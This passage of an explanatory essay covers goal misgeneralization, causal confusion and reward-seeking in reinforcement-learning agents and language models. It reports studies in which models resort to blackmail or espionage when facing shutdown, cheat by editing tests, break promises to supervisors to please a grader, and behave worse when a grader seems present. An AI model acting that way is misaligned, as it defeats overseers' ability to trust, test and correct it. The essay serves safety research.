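If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary has none to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn a usual level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even from such a mix. The designer therefore doesn't have to know what the proxy is, but the editing program must be able to separate it from the goal, for example by moving the cheese without moving the dish.

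These trials didn't include hazards, but the earlier example of a level worth 100 points suggests that an adversary with exact regrets would concentrate first on hazards the agent fails to recognise. The agent loses 10 points when it fails to recognise a real hazard and only 1 when it goes round a harmless tile. An adversary with estimated regrets could leave false alarms uncorrected, because an agent that has always gone round the tile has never scored more than 99 in that level, so its estimated regret is zero.

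### Getting more out of recordings

An agent that can still act and collect rewards could explore, and might discover that touching a bare wall gives no reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards, so it can only examine that data more closely.

In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) argue that such recordings often include some that break the misleading correlation. Earlier researchers had reduced causal confusion by giving those recordings more weight, but they had to know the correlation first. Gupta and colleagues tried to find the recordings automatically. They tested their approach in a grid world with traffic lights, a maze where the goal usually appeared in the same position, and a car-racing game where successive actions were highly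 correlated.

Their method trains several value networks on the same data and samples moments more often when the networks disagree about them. It measures disagreement by comparing how much higher each network scores an action than the alternatives in the same situation, because the raw values can be misleading. For example, one network might value two actions at 5 and 7 and another at 105 and 107. These values are far apart, but both networks score the second action 2 points higher. The researchers also tried sampling the moments with the largest prediction error.

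Sampling recordings uniformly also reduced causal confusion if training went on long enough, but active sampling did so much more efficiently. We would expect both results from the two-weight coin game. When 0.1% of attempts separated the coin from the wall, the wall's weight took about 13,900 attempts to halve. If a sampling rule raised the share of such attempts to 10%, halving the weight would take roughly 140 attempts.

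A rule based on disagreement performed best, and how much it helped depended heavily on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. No sampling rule can help if the recordings never show the coin and the wall apart. If they show them apart only once or twice, a large network might memorise those cases.

### Asking for help, and why the agent may not ask

An agent could also ask an expert when it meets something it doesn't understand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this option for cases where no distinguishing levels are available before deployment. They cite 2024 work by Trinh and colleagues on detecting when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation and having it ask an expert, at a cost, for the right action.

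The difficulty is that a causally confused agent may be in trouble without being unsure. Consider five critics in the coin game, all trained on levels where the coin and wall appear together and the wall's signal is twice as strong. Their starting weights differ slightly, between −0.1 and 0.1. After training, they predict the following:

| What the agent sees | Predictions of the five critics | Actual reward |
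|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 10 | 10 |
| Wall alone | Between about 7.9 and 8.1 | 0 |
| Coin alone | Between about 1.9 and 2.1 | 10 |

The critics nearly agree in every case, including the two where they are badly wrong, so an agent that asked for help whenever they differed by more than 1 would never ask. They agree because they share a bias towards the stronger signal, which nothing in their training corrected. Disagreement would be a better warning where chance decides which feature each network uses, as it apparently did for the maze agents that split between red and green lines.

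The policy's own confidence has the same weakness. Suppose an agent has learned to run right with 99% probability whenever it sees open ground. A coin behind it doesn't change the ground ahead, so its confidence stays at 99%. The agent could instead check how unusual the whole picture looks, but a coin takes up very little of the screen. A new background would look far more unusual and would lead the agent to ask a question it doesn't need to ask.

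A robot that has learned to avoid red lamps might walk confidently towards a saw that has no lamp, because the corridor ahead has everything it associates with safety. The recordings in Gupta and colleagues' method include the reward, so a confident mistake shows up as a large prediction error. An agent deciding whether to ask for help can't catch its mistake this way because it doesn't yet know the outcome.

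### Training two rival explanations

De Haan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking their expert about situations where rival policies disagreed. A similar method can work when the rival explanations are about reward.

Armstrong and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, in which one network makes several predictions. Training fits each prediction to the labelled data and discourages the predictions from resembling each other on a second, unlabelled set. In the coin game, a prediction based on the coin and one based on the wall are identical in every training level, so the method needs pictures of other levels to separate them. These pictures don't need reward labels.

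Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to the moved coin in *CoinRun* with their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). Their agent first trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. It moved mainly right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

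A person can choose between the candidates by looking at one high-scoring picture from each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the changed levels, using the chosen function in place of the game's reward. A "prudent" version skipped the question and maximised the average of the two functions. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
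|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right and ignores the screen | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent's small lead probably came from surviving better on its way to the right. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

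This is good evidence that the ACE agent had learned to seek the coin, although it failed to get it in more than a quarter of levels. The scores don't show whether those failures came from an imperfect reward function or from deaths and unreachable jumps. Training another agent with the true reward for the same 100,000 steps would have helped separate these explanations. ACE is also proprietary and its developers ran the test, which makes the result harder to assess.

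The agent received no reward from the game in the new levels, but it had pictures from them and time to practise there. The method also assumes that one of its candidates is right and, in the version that did best, that a person can recognise the right one from a picture. The person's choice provides information about the reward, even if only a single bit.

The prudent agent doesn't need that bit of information, but its approach depends on the goals being compatible. In CoinRun they are, because an agent can collect the coin and then carry on to the end. If the candidates were "saws are harmful" and "lamps are harmful", averaging them would make an agent avoid both. That is reasonably safe, but the agent would keep avoiding harmless lamps, and if it had to pass one to do its job, it would still need someone to ask.

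### Telling a model why before showing it what to do

With language models, a developer can state the assumption in words. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports on a study led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers trained models on documents that explained the reasons for certain behaviour, then on examples of that behaviour.

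One experiment trained two copies of a model on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first went on to favour pro-American policies, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so the documents determined which one each model applied to new subjects.

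The researchers also tested scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or espionage after learning that someone is about to shut it down. Reading the explanations first reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The documents had to present the behaviour as following from the values, not just mention the two together.

This directly supplies a missing attribution, but the model will learn whatever reason the documents give, including a wrong one. The researchers also had not tested whether the effect persists under stronger pressure such as reinforcement learning.

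### A shortcut that is wrong half the time

In the grid worlds, ordinary training needed only a 10% share of distinguishing levels. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found a case where even 50% was not enough in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

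The researchers then tested the models with wrong hints only. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint. Those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, and those trained without hints, showed almost no such effect.

Training situations that separate a cause from its correlates probably do little good if the agent can't yet do what the designer wants. A hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing among four options, so if the small model's own arithmetic was right less than half the time, following the hint was its best strategy. The mouse in the grid worlds, however, could already find its way around a maze, so it had an easy alternative to running to the corner.

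Soubki and colleagues measure this kind of spread with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, it becomes

change in the trait's average level = covariance of *ω* and *s*

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half the answers follow the hint, and a step makes those answers 10% more probable and the others 10% less probable. The covariance is 0.05, so hint-following rises from 50% to 55%. The rise depends only on whether answers that followed the hint became more probable, not on whether the hint caused the reward.

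The equation closely accounted for the changes in the experiment, but it describes a training step that has already happened and can't forecast a whole training run. A developer could use it to see which unintended habits are growing while the reward still looks fine.

### What varied training leaves in place

Adding variety to training can break only those correlations that don't hold everywhere. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores its outputs, for instance by running tests on its code. The model earns reward only if its output passes the grader's checks, whatever the task, so varying the tasks can't break the correlation between passing those checks and earning reward.

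A model that learns to pursue the grader's approval isn't causally confused in the strict sense. Good work leads to approval and approval leads to reward, so approval is the more direct cause. Bad code that passes a faulty test, for example, still earns the reward. The designer wanted the model to care about good work, so this failure is closer to goal misgeneralization. Training an agent to rely on direct causes of reward could make it more likely.

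The coin agent could not have learned this, because its screen did not show the program that checked whether it had touched the coin. A language model can learn about tests and graders from text, and may find the grading script in its working folder.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training steps. If all of them use one kind of task, every step can reinforce both a habit that works only on that task and a general strategy of satisfying the grader. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, only 10 reinforce each local habit, while all 1,000 still reinforce the general strategy. Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favour satisfying the grader instead. But wherever the grader is flawed, satisfying it earns more reward than doing what the user wants.

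Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start of training, the more varied the training has to be before that reasoning takes over. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. In the toy model, enough variety can produce reward-seeking even when the starting probability is low.

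Varying the training levels, for example by placing coins at random, is still a good idea for an agent that can see only the game. But if a model can work out how its trainers judge it, more variety may replace many small mistakes with a single general mistake.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model that wants to please its grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two motives by changing what the model believes about the grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs affect the model's behaviour, so the experiment is an intervention much like moving the coin.

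The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader rewards without showing how any model responds. The researchers couldn't rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

A single belief wasn't enough either. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. For the first, the documents said that the grader preferred one style and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. For the second copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure is how much more often the first copy uses the style:

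gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the other authority prefers it

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. To check the measure, the researchers trained each model to please one particular authority. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the model trained to please users favored them over the grader, possibly because that training hadn't fully worked.

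They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the grader's gap grew only because later models were better at absorbing the documents.

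The most worrying result comes from an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

| What the documents said | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
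| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

With the second set of documents, the late model looks more honest than the early one. A developer who tested only that condition could conclude that training had made the model more honest, when it had actually made the model more responsive to the grader's apparent preferences. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets lowered the early model's rate. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

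Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

### How far the evidence goes

The o3 result comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Grader-following increased during training, but the researchers didn't compare more varied training with less varied training. The evidence that variety itself encourages reward-seeking therefore still comes mainly from the mathematical models.

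vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers, but it isn't strong evidence against the original result. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the procedure needs more work.

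Grader-following may also depend on whether a grader seems to be present. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It learned to cheat on benchmarks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply with such requests by saying that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

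This suggests that experimenters testing whether an agent avoids harm should vary whether the agent has reason to think someone is scoring it, and what it thinks the scorer rewards, in addition to the usual changes to the hazard's location and appearance.

Even if such a test finds a problem, more training may not remove it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets full reward, so ordinary training has nothing to penalise. Training against a particular bad action might only teach the model that graders dislike it in that setting. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is one of several related things such a model might come to pursue, each with different risks.

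Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. That could work for a visible habit like following hints, although suppressing one habit can strengthen another, as happened with the penalty on answer length. Such a penalty is harder to apply to grader-following, because a single answer doesn't reveal it. A model can produce the same output whether it keeps its promise because it values honesty or because it expects a grader to check.
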